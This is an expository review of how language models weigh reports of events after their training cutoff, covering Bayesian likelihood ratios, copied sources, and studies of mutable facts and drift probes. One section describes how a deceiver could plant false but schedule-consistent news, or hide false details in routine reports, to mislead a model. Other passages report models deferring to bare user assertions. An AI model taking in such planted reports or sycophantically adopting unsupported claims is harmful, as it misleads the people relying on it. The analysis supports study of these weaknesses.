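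Hume scholar Peter Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, calls both the interpretation and the assessment of Hume's argument "highly controversial". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a reading on which Hume's rule follows from Bayes' theorem. If the report is almost certain to exist when the event is real, belief passes 50% once the event is more probable than a report of it arising without the event. A shock with a prior of 0.2% then needs a source that would produce the false report less than once in 500 times. Millican holds that Hume meant the typical error rate of a whole type of testimony, not the chance that one particular report is false.

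The particular report is a better guide for judging news than the newspaper's average accuracy. That average covers football scores, court reports and rumours about ministers, which are not equally accurate. If a model used the average for everything, its confidence would be too high for the rumours and too low for the scores.

Hume and Price also differed over the value of past experience. Hume thought that an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost had "reasoned justly". Price, discussing a similar story about a king of Siam, blamed the king's disbelief on ignorance, since experience of a hot country is a poor guide to a cold one. A model is in a similar position after its cutoff. If a leader was in office throughout the training data, that helps the model estimate how often such leaders leave, but it isn't direct evidence of whether this one has left since.

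### When several outlets count as several reports

If reports are independent, a model can multiply their likelihood ratios. Two reports with a ratio of 20 each have a combined ratio of 400, and three have a combined ratio of 8,000. For the leader whose sudden death had a prior of 0.2%, two such reports raise the probability to 44%, and three raise it to 94%.

Charles Babbage, who designed early computing machines, used this argument against Hume in the 1830s. He claimed that enough independent witnesses could outweigh any improbability, provided that each spoke the truth more often than not. Earman shows that a weaker condition is enough, namely that each witness is more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not. Twenty independent reports with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise the 0.2% to 87%.

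Two reports are independent here if, once we know whether the event happened, one report makes the other no more or less likely. The reports can still be related, since good reporters will all tend to write about the same real event. Two outlets meet this condition if each sent its own reporter, or if one relied on the hospital and the other on the leader's family. They don't meet it if both could be misled in the same way, such as by trusting the same forged press release.

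Newspapers routinely get their reports from the same source, because they reprint news agency stories and rewrite press releases. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a study of how language models treat duplicated news, notes that the newsroom two-source rule requires two independent sources, not two publications. It also warns against merging all reports of one event, since that would discard real confirmations along with the copies.

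Even a small chance that one outlet copies another makes the second report much weaker evidence. Suppose a second outlet has the same habits as the site with a 60% chance of carrying the true story and a 3% chance of carrying the false one. If the two outlets work independently, the second report's ratio is 20. If the second outlet has a 10% chance of copying the first, whether or not the story is true, it runs the story 64% of the time if it is true (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) and 12.7% of the time if it is false (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03), so the ratio falls to about 5.

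| Chance that the second outlet copies | Ratio added by the second report | Belief in the 0.2% shock after both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 44% |
| 10% | 5.0 | 17% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 6% |
| 100% | 1 | 4% |

Further outlets help even less if the copying continues. Earman gives the example of alien abduction reports. Many people tell similar stories, and he takes the similarity as evidence of what they have seen on television. The philosopher Arif Ahmed went further in 2015 and argued that separate witnesses plausibly never have the independence Babbage's argument needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also conceded that dependent witnesses can still build a strong case, so long as the value of each extra report does not shrink too quickly.

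Repeating a source's information should add almost nothing to the likelihood ratio, but language models do not reliably discount repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media accounts, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference.

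### What a model's silence proves

A model should not doubt a report of a leader's sudden death after its training cutoff just because it has no memory of the death. The likelihood ratio for a missing memory is the chance of having no memory if the report is true divided by the chance of having none if it is false. For a shock after the cutoff, both chances are close to 1, because the memory would be missing either way. The ratio is therefore about 1, and the missing memory should not change the probability that the model assigns to the report.

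For an event well inside the training data, such as the death of a US president in 2019, the ratio might be as low as 1 in 10,000. Near the cutoff, it lies between that and 1. If a model can recall 30% of comparable events from a given month, its failure to recall an event has a ratio of 0.7, which is only weak evidence that the event didn't happen. A model's knowledge often thins out months before its stated cutoff, so the evidence is often this weak for the last part of the training period.

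*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), a study of forecasting, shows that models' knowledge of events drops close to their own cutoffs. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. GPT-5.1's error rose by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. The models averaged 0.11 on questions from before their cutoffs and 0.24 on later ones, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Human forecasters on the website Metaculus scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same two sets, so the later events were about as hard to predict. The models did worse on them because their training data did not include the outcomes.

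A model's knowledge can also extend past its stated cutoff, by up to a few months according to Paleka and colleagues. So if a model has no knowledge of a huge event said to have happened in the first weeks after that date, this can be slight evidence against the report.

Pęzik and colleagues give an example of a model treating the absence of a report as evidence that nothing has changed. A model asked when the boxer George Foreman died might answer that he "is still alive as of 2025". They call this reasonable given the training data, but Foreman died on 21 March 2025. The training data could support only the claim that he was alive when the data ended. How often models make this mistake probably depends on how their developers trained them to handle uncertainty. Models declined to answer between 13% (Gemma 3-4B) and 99% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of questions about events after the last break in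 their knowledge.

Some changes leave traces before they happen. If the training data should contain those traces, their absence counts against a claim that the change occurred. Suppose companies announce nine in ten planned retirements of chief executives at least six months ahead, and a report claims that a well-known chief executive retired, as long planned, two months after the cutoff. If the training data cover the company well but contain no announcement, the likelihood ratio is about 0.1, and the odds that the report is true fall to about a tenth of what they were. The missing announcement has no bearing on a report that the board dismissed her overnight, since nobody would have announced that in advance. It is also weaker evidence against a retirement long after the cutoff. For a retirement eighteen months after the cutoff, the announcement would probably have come too late for the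 training data.

A model should count the lack of an announced departure only once. If it has already lowered the prior for that reason, it shouldn't divide the odds by ten again when it evaluates the report.

A known schedule can also count against a claim. The next US presidential election after 2024 is due in November 2028, so a report that Americans elected a president in November 2027 conflicts with a date fixed by law. It is much more likely that the report is mistaken than that the election took place. Some states do elect governors in 2027, and a user may have confused one of those elections with a presidential one, or taken a piece of fiction for news. A parliamentary system is more flexible. Britain need not hold a general election before 2029, but a prime minister can call one early, so a report of an election in 2027 describes an unscheduled change with a modest prior probability.

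### False reports that fit the schedule

Reports of scheduled changes are easier to believe than reports of unanticipated ones, and someone who wants to deceive a model can exploit this. Anyone can look up the date of an election, wait until it has passed and write a plausible article naming the wrong winner, or announce the next version of a phone with made-up features. Such a story fits the training data. If a model is more willing to believe a report because it fits the schedule, it may be least careful with the false reports that are easiest to invent.

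A report of an ordinary event can still be almost worthless as evidence. Hume noticed this difficulty with village gossip about marriages, which are common enough that a report of one is easy to believe. He observed that when two young people of similar standing had met twice, the whole neighbourhood said they would marry, because everyone enjoyed passing on the news. He advised waiting for better evidence before believing such reports.

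The schedule sets the prior but gives no information about the source's reliability. If the writer of an article would have written the same thing whoever won the election, the article has a likelihood ratio of 1, and belief that the favourite took over should stay at 22%. A report from an honest news site could justify 85%. A model that raises its belief above 22% because the article fits the schedule has counted the schedule twice, once in the prior and again as a mark of reliability. Matching the calendar can raise the likelihood ratio only if false reports tend to get the calendar wrong, which may be true of careless mistakes but is not true of deliberate inventions.

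Reports from some sources should have a likelihood ratio below 1, meaning that they make a claim less probable. Laplace gave the example of an urn with only two numbers and a witness who tells the truth four times in ten. When this witness announces number 1, its probability drops from 50% to 40%. A deceiver who selects claims because they are plausible and false has the same effect. Suppose a claim has a prior of 90% and the report is five times as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds of the claim being true fall from 9 to 1.8, and its probability falls to 64%.

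This reply does not remove the danger completely. At a prior of 90%, a report that provides no evidence leaves the claim's probability at 90%, and most people would act on that. The model would be right nine times in ten, but only because the event was likely anyway. It would be easy to fool in the remaining cases, and someone planting false updates can look for them. False reports of routine changes can also last longer than sensational ones. If a head of state had died, there would soon be reports everywhere, so a lone report on an obscure site is a reason for doubt. A change of deputy minister might get only one short article, whether the story was true or not.

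A deceiver can also hide an improbable detail, such as a false seat count, in a routine election report. A model that judges the report as a whole will extend its confidence in the election's date to that detail.

### Judging an update by the support available

A model that follows these rules will sometimes believe a false report of a new prime minister or doubt a true report of a leader's death, and neither mistake shows that it reasoned badly.

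In-context updates are changes that a model makes to its answers because of information in the prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) proposes judging these updates ex ante, by the support available when the model answered, rather than by whether the new answer was correct. Credible evidence can point to a false answer, and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. Judging by outcome would also penalize the model for lacking information it could not have used.

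The standard affects how to test models on claims about events after their cutoff. A model can score well by believing everything if all the claims are true but surprising, or by believing nothing if they are all fabricated. A fair test has to vary both the truth of the claims and the quality of the reports, then check whether the model is more confident when the reports are better.

Shapira and colleagues did something close to this with general-knowledge questions. They gave four models suggested answers attributed to the user or to another source. The models adopted a suggestion more often when the source's stated record of accuracy was better, which is the direction Bayes' rule requires. But the models that adopted fewer suggestions from users also adopted fewer from better sources. On a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of those from users and 27%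 of those from trustworthy sources such as experts and textbooks. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

Opus 5 looks like a much better reasoner than Sonnet 5 if resistance to users is the only measure. By the ex ante standard, however, it updated too little, hardly changing even for sources that deserved a high likelihood ratio. Sonnet 5 distinguished slightly more between the two kinds of source but gave far too much weight to a bare assertion. The questions had fixed answers that the models could have learned in training, so their own knowledge was a legitimate reason to resist. They would not have that reason for an event after the cutoff, so the same resistance would be harder to defend.

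## Whether models treat changeable facts differently from fixed ones

Claims about events after a training cutoff mostly concern mutable facts, meaning facts that can change over time, such as who holds an office. A model should revise its answers about mutable facts more readily than those about fixed ones. A user who names a new prime minister may well be reporting a change, but one who names a new birthplace for Aristotle is almost certainly mistaken. In 2024, two groups led from the University of Copenhagen looked for this difference in models and reached opposite conclusions.

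### MuLan and its control class

In *MULAN*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from 35 Wikidata relations, which are types of fact such as "head coach of". Each relation supplied up to 1,500 unfinished sentences for a model to complete, such as "The capital of Germany is".

| Class | Relations | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, one answer | 12 | Place of birth, native language, capital |
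| Fixed, several answers | 10 | Bordering countries, awards received, languages spoken |
| Mutable | 13 | Head of government, head coach, employer |

Fixed facts with several answers, such as which countries border France, serve as a control. Developers shuffle the training data, so sentences about Gianluigi Buffon playing for Juventus and for Paris Saint-Germain appear in no particular order, as do sentences about France bordering Germany and the Netherlands. A model may be less sure of Buffon's club than of his birthplace only because it has learned two clubs and one birthplace. A difference between changeable facts and fixed facts with several answers is better evidence that the model has learned something about change itself.

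MuLan's labels for fixed and changeable facts are rough. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, point out that a town's sister cities, which MuLan counts as fixed, can change. A company's headquarters, which MuLan also counts as fixed, can change too.

Fierro and colleagues tested six models with about 7 billion parameters each. Three were base models (LLaMA, Llama-2 and Falcon), and the other three were versions of them trained to follow instructions (Alpaca, Llama-2-Chat and Falcon-Instruct).

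### Lower confidence and a readable signal

Confidence here means the probability that a model gave to the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer. All six models were least confident about changeable facts. Llama-2 averaged 0.55 on fixed facts with one answer, 0.41 on fixed facts with several answers and 0.28 on changeable facts. Having several answers can explain the drop to 0.41, but not the further drop to 0.28.

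Ignorance could explain much of the rest. Llama-2 scored 51 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer on fixed facts with several answers, and 27 on mutable facts. On heads of government, no model scored above 11, even though the scoring accepted any officeholder listed in Wikidata. The mutable facts were also about more obscure subjects, which had Wikipedia pages in 65 languages on average, compared with 103 for the control class. A model may therefore be unsure of a mutable fact because it never learned it well, rather than because it has learned that such facts change. Llama-2-Chat didn't show much doubt about mutable facts. Its score fell from 51 on fixed facts with several answers to 32 on mutable ones, but its confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.79.

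More direct evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Fierro and colleagues trained linear probes to tell sentences stating changeable facts from sentences stating fixed ones, using three relations from each class, and tested them on relations they had not seen. The probes were 85–89% accurate when the fixed facts had one answer and 74–88% accurate when they had several. A classifier given only the words of the sentence templates was 64% and 60% accurate, respectively. The frequency of the subjects didn't explain the result either, since the probes were much more accurate than guesses based on frequency.

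The check on template words does not cover the answers, which differ in kind between the two classes. Seven of the 13 mutable relations have a person as the answer, while among the 22 fixed relations only "named after" often does. A rule that called a relation mutable whenever its answer is a person would classify about 70% of the unseen relations correctly. The best probes beat that by nearly 20 percentage points, but the weakest (Llama-2-Chat, when separating mutable facts from fixed facts with several answers) beat it by only four. The activations therefore probably carry some information about mutability, but less than the probes' accuracy suggests.

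### Updates that begin with "Imagine that"

To test in-context updates, Fierro and colleagues selected facts that each model had answered perfectly and with high confidence. They replaced each correct answer with another from the same relation and put the new fact in a prompt of the form "Imagine that [new fact]. Then, [unfinished sentence]". They counted the update as successful if the model completed the sentence with exactly the new answer.

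| Model | Fixed, one answer | Fixed, several answers | Mutable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Alpaca | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Llama-2 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Falcon | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Falcon-Instruct | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

Five of the six models accepted changes to mutable facts more often than changes to fixed facts with one answer. LLaMA did the reverse. Its rates match 127 successes out of 177 for these fixed facts and 104 out of 177 for mutable facts, a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

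Only Llama-2-Chat, Falcon and Falcon-Instruct did clearly better on mutable facts than on the control class. Llama-2 did better by 13 facts out of 182, which could easily be chance, and Alpaca and LLaMA did slightly worse.

The control also works less well here than it did for confidence. If a prompt tells a model to imagine that Chile borders Norway, Chile still borders Argentina in that scenario, so a model that answers "Argentina" has not rejected the premise. The scoring counts that answer as a failure anyway. A new head of government, by contrast, replaces the old one, so some of the gap between mutable facts and the control may come from the scoring.

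### DynamicQA's opposite result

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, gave models passages from Wikipedia instead of an instruction to imagine something. They took trivia questions from an existing set, found a passage containing each answer, and made a second version with a similar but wrong answer. They called a fact "temporal" if Wikidata showed more than one edit to it and "static" if it showed none. This gave 2,495 temporal questions and 2,500 static ones. They added 694 questions on disputed matters, taken from edit wars on controversial Wikipedia articles.

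Their coherent persuasion score measures how far a passage shifts a model's answers. The model answers each question ten times without the passage and ten times with it, and another model sorts each set of answers into groups with the same meaning. Every group g has a probability distribution p_g, averaged over the tokens of its answers. The score is the average distance between the groups without the passage and the groups with it:

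score = average of KL(p_g, p_h) over all pairs (g, h)

Here g is a group of answers given without the passage, h is a group of answers given with it, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The score measures the size of the shift, not whether the model moved to the passage's answer. Marjanović and colleagues counted that separately, calling a case "persuaded" if the model switched to the passage's answer and "stubborn" if it kept a different answer of its own.

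| Model | Score, static / temporal | Persuaded, static / temporal | Stubborn, static / temporal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-Chat | 6.87 / 6.59 | 78% / 61% | 6.2% / 9.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.86 / 5.63 | 71% / 52% | 5.4% / 7.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.16 / 3.96 | 61% / 45% | 6.9% / 7.5% |

Temporal facts were harder to update on every measure. Among the temporal facts, those with more edits had lower persuasion scores in Llama-2-Chat (correlation −0.27). That is stronger than the correlation with the subject's popularity (0.10), but it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the score. Marjanović and colleagues concluded that the facts that change most often will be hard to update with retrieved documents. A conference keynote paper, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), repeats the finding.

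In their counts, the persuaded share is 17 to 19 percentage points lower for temporal facts, but the stubborn share is only 0.6 to 3.2 points higher. Most of the shortfall must come from cases where the model changed its answer after reading the passage, but not to the answer in the passage. Models that resisted change would have kept their old answers, so a simpler explanation is that the temporal questions or their passages were harder to interpret.

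The definition of "temporal" is a larger problem. Shrinivasan and Razniewski found that most Wikidata edits are repairs. DynamicQA also uses the same relations for its static and temporal facts, so its temporal class includes questions about who directed a film, and those answers don't change however often editors correct the entry.

### Each method on the other's data

In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues in Glasgow (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement. They first repeated both studies and confirmed the main results of each. They also found an error in DynamicQA's code, which compared answers given without a passage to the incorrect substitute answer as well as to the correct one. Fixing it raised the measured accuracy of those answers but didn't affect the findings on persuasion.

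They then ran each method on the other study's data, turning DynamicQA's questions into unfinished sentences and MuLan's sentences into questions. MuLan had no passages, so they had Llama-3.3-70B write one for each fact and used another model to discard any passage that didn't clearly support its fact. Both studies had tested Llama-2-Chat, so its results can be compared across all four combinations.

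| Data | Method | Fixed facts | Changeable facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuLan | Update success | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| MuLan | Persuasion score | 5.95 | 7.12 |
| DynamicQA | Update success | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| DynamicQA | Persuasion score | 6.86 | 6.61 |

The direction of the result depends on the dataset rather than the method. Dey and colleagues tested three models on MuLan's data, and in all three the persuasion score was higher for mutable facts than for either class of fixed facts. They conclude that MuLan's finding holds under both methods.

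DynamicQA's finding only partly held when MuLan's update test was applied to DynamicQA's data. Three of four models updated temporal facts less often than static ones, but Llama-2 showed almost no difference (0.56 and 0.55). Only two of the four were less accurate on temporal facts, whereas DynamicQA had found this in every model. All four were slightly more confident about temporal facts, the opposite of MuLan's pattern. Dey and colleagues note that other research links high confidence to resistance to updates, so the models may have resisted updates because they were sure of their answers, whether or not the facts could change.

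Dey and colleagues also found that 1,369 of DynamicQA's 2,495 temporal facts had an edit count of just two, compared with one for the static facts by their count. A single correction or spelling change could be enough to class a fact as temporal. There is therefore little reason to consider these facts changeable, and they make up more than half of the class, so DynamicQA's result is weak evidence about how models treat facts that really change.

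Part of the apparent support for MuLan also comes from how the measures work. In half the cases, the passage gives the right answer, and a model that already knew it can't count as persuaded. Llama-2-Chat knew 56% of MuLan's fixed facts with one answer and 39% of its mutable facts, so the passages could change more of its answers about mutable facts. That difference alone would produce a gap of about nine percentage points in the persuaded share, and the observed gap was nine points (70% for fixed facts and 80% for mutable ones). The persuasion score probably has the same bias, since a passage that confirms an answer barely shifts it. A simpler measure is how often the models gave the passage's answer, whatever they had said before. They did so more often for fixed facts than for mutable ones (98% and 94% for Llama-2-Chat, 90% and 80% for Qwen2). MuLan's own update test is still the better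 evidence because it avoids this problem by using only facts that the model already knew.

Finally, Dey and colleagues repeated the update test on MuLan's data with three sizes of Gemma 3, a newer family of models from Google.

| Model | Fixed, one answer | Fixed, several answers | Mutable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.694 | 0.462 | 0.687 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.377 | 0.244 | 0.474 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.438 | 0.321 | 0.437 |

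In the reported MuLan results, mutable facts are harder to update than fixed ones in the smallest (1B) and largest (12B) models and easier in the middle one. But the differences for the 1B and 12B models are only 0.007 and 0.001. Distinguishing a gap of 0.007 from chance would take more than 30,000 facts per class, and MuLan has at most about 17,000, so these two models are better described as showing no difference. Mutable facts were easier to update than the control class at all three sizes, though the scoring problem with bordering countries applies here too.

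Dey and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether outside information reliably resolves conflicts over facts that change. Their results support the narrower claim that some small models adopt a stated update to a changeable fact more readily than one to a fixed fact, while others treat the two alike.

### Imagining a change and believing it

Even where the difference is real, it doesn't show that a model judges reports of change well. A person told to imagine that Lyon is the capital of France will complete the next sentence with "Lyon" and still believe that the capital is Paris. MuLan's prompt is the same kind of instruction, so its success rate mainly measures compliance. Models may follow the instruction more easily for a new head coach than for a new birthplace, perhaps because their training data include many sentences about coaches being replaced. That would show some sensitivity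 to the kind of fact, but it wouldn't show that a model would accept a news report about a new coach as true.

The invented changes are also poor examples of news. Fierro and colleagues drew each new answer at random from answers to other questions about the same relation, so one country's new head of government could be the sitting leader of another. Such a change has a prior probability close to zero, even just after an election. A model that accepted every change would score perfectly, while one that rejected implausible changes would score badly. DynamicQA's substitutes resemble the original answers more closely, but they are still false, and a model succeeds by following them.

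Neither study's update test gives the model the current date, so the model may be unable to identify which of several past answers is wanted. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, show how much a date can matter. They collected 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 in five kinds of post, including heads of state, chief executives and head coaches. They asked four base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters who held each post, with and without a date.

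For some handovers, the model had learned both the old and new holders' names. It gave the old name when asked without a date but could give the new one when the prompt included a date. These cases made up 4–10% of the handovers for which the model could recall the new holder at all, and the share was highest for heads of state. In these cases, a simple date at the start of the prompt produced the new name 61–81% of the time.

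MuLan accepts former holders of an office as well as current ones when it scores answers, so a "memorised" head coach may already be out of date, and the model may also have learned a successor's name. An update can then be easy because the model already associates the job with several names, even if it has learned nothing general about how often coaches change. Dates in the prompts could have helped separate these two explanations.

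MuLan also doesn't separate scheduled from unanticipated change. Its mutable class includes heads of government, whose elections are often on a known date, as well as unmarried partners, record labels and football clubs. Fierro and colleagues report update success for the class as a whole, so their figures can't show whether updates succeed more often for heads of government than for partners. Even a breakdown by relation wouldn't separate the two kinds of change, since a president can leave on schedule or without warning.

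### Larger and newer models

The largest model in the reproduction by Dey and colleagues has 12 billion parameters, and no one appears to have published a comparison like MuLan's on a leading model. Newer studies of conflicts between memory and context often don't consider whether facts change. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), for example, lists temporal aspects among the things it leaves out.

The nearest substitute is a preprint by an independent researcher, Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). Venkata put a single false sentence before each of 450 trivia questions and tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Claude gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first answered from memory and then saw the same sentence attributed to a "new source", the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

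In this second condition, models were more likely to keep their answers about popular subjects. The number of Wikidata edits had no effect after controlling for popularity. This is evidence against DynamicQA's finding that context is less likely to change models' answers about heavily edited facts. But it is only weak evidence about changeable facts, because the questions came from the same collection that DynamicQA used and were mostly about stable matters, such as directors and authors. Jeripity Venkata suggests that edit counts might matter more for facts that change, but didn't test this.

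The wording of the task had a much larger effect. Models told to use only the document followed the false sentence nearly every time, while those told to use their own knowledge followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. If an instruction can change the rate this much, differences of ten or fifteen percentage points under MuLan's "Imagine that" prompt may not carry over to other wordings. Rates near 99% for a single sentence also leave almost no room for a model to treat mutable facts differently.

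Larger models can usually recognize mutable facts when prompted directly. Pletenev and colleagues tested whether 12 models could identify which real users' questions had answers that would change over time. Llama 3.1 70B did best, averaging 0.875 over seven languages, where 1 is perfect and guessing gets 0.637. GPT-4.1 scored 0.807. A classifier trained on MuLan's categories scored only 0.340, well below guessing, which suggests that MuLan's division of relations into fixed and mutable transfers poorly to everyday questions.

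They also tested whether the models were less certain of answers that tend to change, much as MuLan had tested confidence. The correlations were weak, between 0.17 and 0.35. Models can therefore recognise that a fact is changeable when asked, yet be only slightly less sure of their answer.

At least one deployed system searches the web more often when an answer could change. Pletenev and colleagues put 400 questions to GPT-4o through its web interface and compared what predicted its searches. Searching had a correlation of 0.66 with human labels of whether the answer could change and 0.77 with the predictions of their own classifier, but no more than 0.36 with any measure of uncertainty. They acknowledge that this behaviour may come from a rule about when to search rather than from the model's own judgement.

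Models seem to have only a rough idea of how often facts change. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) asked six models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to sort questions into 12 classes by how soon their answers would change, from "within an hour" to "never". The most accurate, Gemma 3 27B given a few examples, chose the correct class 52% of the time and came within one class 79% of the time. Another language model wrote the reference labels, and human judges agreed with only 76% of them, so a perfect score was not realistic.

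Models did much worse when a fact's rate of change depended on the calendar. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, can change within hours during the Games and not at all for years between them. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B such questions in two contexts, each calling for a different rate-of-change class. It was right 47% of the time in one context and 45% in the other, but right in both for only 15% of questions. If its two answers had been unrelated, it would have been right in both about 21% of the time, so it probably tended to repeat the same class whatever the context. A model that does this would estimate the same chance of an office changing hands in the week of an election as in any other week.

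## Whether models can tell that a fact is probably out of date

A model may recognise that football clubs often change coaches but be unable to judge whether a particular club has probably done so since the training cutoff. That judgement depends on the usual rate of change, the time that has passed, and any scheduled dates in between. The most direct evidence on whether models can make it comes from a search inside small models for a signal that a fact is probably out of date.

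### A probe for drift

A fact has drifted if it was true at the training cutoff and has since changed. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners. Each question, such as who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, named a year between 2010 and 2026. They counted a question as drifted if the person or group holding the role in that year had taken over after the model's cutoff.

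They then trained a linear probe for each model, which multiplies each of the model's internal activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Fierro and colleagues had used such probes to tell changeable facts from fixed ones, but here every fact was changeable and the probe had to identify the ones that had changed. The activations came from the first word of the model's answer, and no fact appeared in both the training and test questions.

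The measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen drifted question higher than a randomly chosen undrifted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Model | Cutoff | Drifted questions answered wrongly | AUROC of the probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | September 2022 | 1,219 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 499 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | December 2023 | 489 | 0.93 |
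| Qwen-2.5 7B | June 2024 | 263 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2 9B | June 2024 | 262 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2 2B | June 2024 | 257 | 0.84 |

Methods that rely on a model's uncertainty, or on signs that its answer is wrong, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57 on the same task. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that models represent drift separately from uncertainty and correctness. When they removed from the activations ten directions that predicted uncertainty or correctness and retrained the drift probe, its AUROC changed by at most 0.012.

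This independence is partly due to how little the models knew. They nearly always gave a wrong answer when a fact had drifted, but across the whole set they were also right on only 8% to 24% of the questions about unchanged facts, so a wrong answer was hardly a sign of drift. If they had been right about most unchanged facts, a detector of wrong answers would have found much of the drift. The link could therefore be much stronger in a large model that knows most of these office-holders. Elbadry and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for such models.

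Confidence was also more informative than the near-chance scores suggest. When a model named a former holder for a drifted fact, it was more confident than in its median correct answer 31% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if confidence were uninformative.

The former holders in this group had all left before the cutoff. Llama-2, for example, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, although the club had dismissed him well before the model's training data ended. The more familiar kind of outdated answer, which names whoever held the post at the cutoff, was less common, accounting for 165 of Llama-2's 1,219 drifted questions and 19 of Qwen-2.5's 263. In most of the rest, the models named someone who had never held the post.

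### What the probe may be detecting

A model's weights contain no record of changes after its training data ended. The probe must therefore be using something that makes a change more likely, such as the type of fact, the usual length of a term, the time since the last change or the year in the question.

A question about a year before the cutoff can never count as drifted, so a probe could score well just by recognising early years. To address this, Elbadry and colleagues trained and tested the probes in the table only on questions about later years. This lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average, which they treat as an upper limit on the year's contribution.

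However, the restriction removes only the difference between years before and after the cutoff. After the cutoff, drift still becomes more likely with time. For Llama-2, a coach has had over three years since the cutoff to lose the job if the question is about 2026, but little more than one if it is about early 2024. A probe can therefore still gain from using the year, and the fall of 0.07 doesn't measure that gain.

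An example with invented rates shows how well such shortcuts could work. Suppose coaches leave at a rate of 0.6 a year, heads of government at 0.25, chairs at 0.2 and owners at 0.05, and the questions are spread evenly over these four types and over one, two, three and four years after the cutoff. A score based only on the year would have an AUROC of 0.65. A score based only on the type of fact would have 0.74, and a score based on both would have 0.80, without any knowledge of the particular club or country.

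The real probes did better than that, so they may have used more specific information, such as an election due soon after the cutoff. The true rates may also differ more between types than the invented ones do. But unanticipated changes limit how well any probe could do. If two coaches have the same chance of dismissal and one loses his job, the training data can't show which, and a probe would rank the pair correctly half the time.

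Pęzik and colleagues found that cutoffs are blurred, so text from after the stated date could also have raised the scores. A model that had seen a little of this text might have learned of some changes that Elbadry and colleagues counted as unknowable. A model whose knowledge ended before the stated date would have missed some changes that they assumed it knew.

The probes for the models with earlier cutoffs had the highest scores. These probes may have used the year, which would help more for those models because their questions span more years after the cutoff. They may also have learned better from more examples, since Llama-2 had over four times as many drifted questions as Qwen-2.5.

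### The same question put to two models

Elbadry and colleagues answer these doubts mainly with a test that compares pairs of models with different cutoffs. They selected facts that changed between the two cutoffs and gave both models the same questions. For example, Josh Shapiro succeeded Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023, after Llama-2's cutoff but before Qwen-2.5's. If the probes work, they should give a question about the governor in 2024 a high score in Llama-2 and a low score in Qwen-2.5.

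The model with the earlier cutoff almost always had the higher score. For Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5, the probability of this was 0.992, based on 985 questions, and across twelve pairs it ranged from 0.975 to 0.998. It was also 0.992, based on 128 questions, for Mistral and Llama-3.1, whose cutoffs are only three months apart. Elbadry and colleagues argue that this rules out any explanation based on the question itself, including its year, because both models received the same text.

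The argument would work if both models shared one probe, but each has its own, trained on labels that depend on that model's cutoff. The probe for Llama-2 could therefore learn that 2024 is well after the cutoff, and the probe for Qwen-2.5 that it isn't. Probes that ignored the fact and measured only the time from the cutoff to the year in the question would score Llama-2 higher every time, giving a perfect result of 1.0.

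A fairer test would add facts that did not change between the two cutoffs. If Llama-2's score is also higher on those by a similar margin, the probes mostly measure elapsed time. The test could instead ask each model about a year equally far beyond its own cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues report neither comparison, so the year could still explain their result.

One result suggests that the probes use more than the year. Elbadry and colleagues compared two groups of questions about years after the cutoff. The model wrongly named a former holder in both groups, but the post had changed hands since the cutoff only in the first. For Llama-2, the average score was 4.09 in the first group and −5.66 in the second, and the other five models showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. The year alone would be unlikely to separate the groups so widely, but the groups could also differ in their mix of questions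 about coaches and owners.

A warning system can reasonably use elapsed time and the type of fact, as the survival formula does. But a developer could get this information from the question and the date without examining the model's activations. The probe therefore needs to be compared with a simple estimate based on type, year and typical tenure, similar to Zhang and Choi's duration predictions. Elbadry and colleagues compare their probe mainly with measures of uncertainty and correctness, which were not designed to detect outdated facts.

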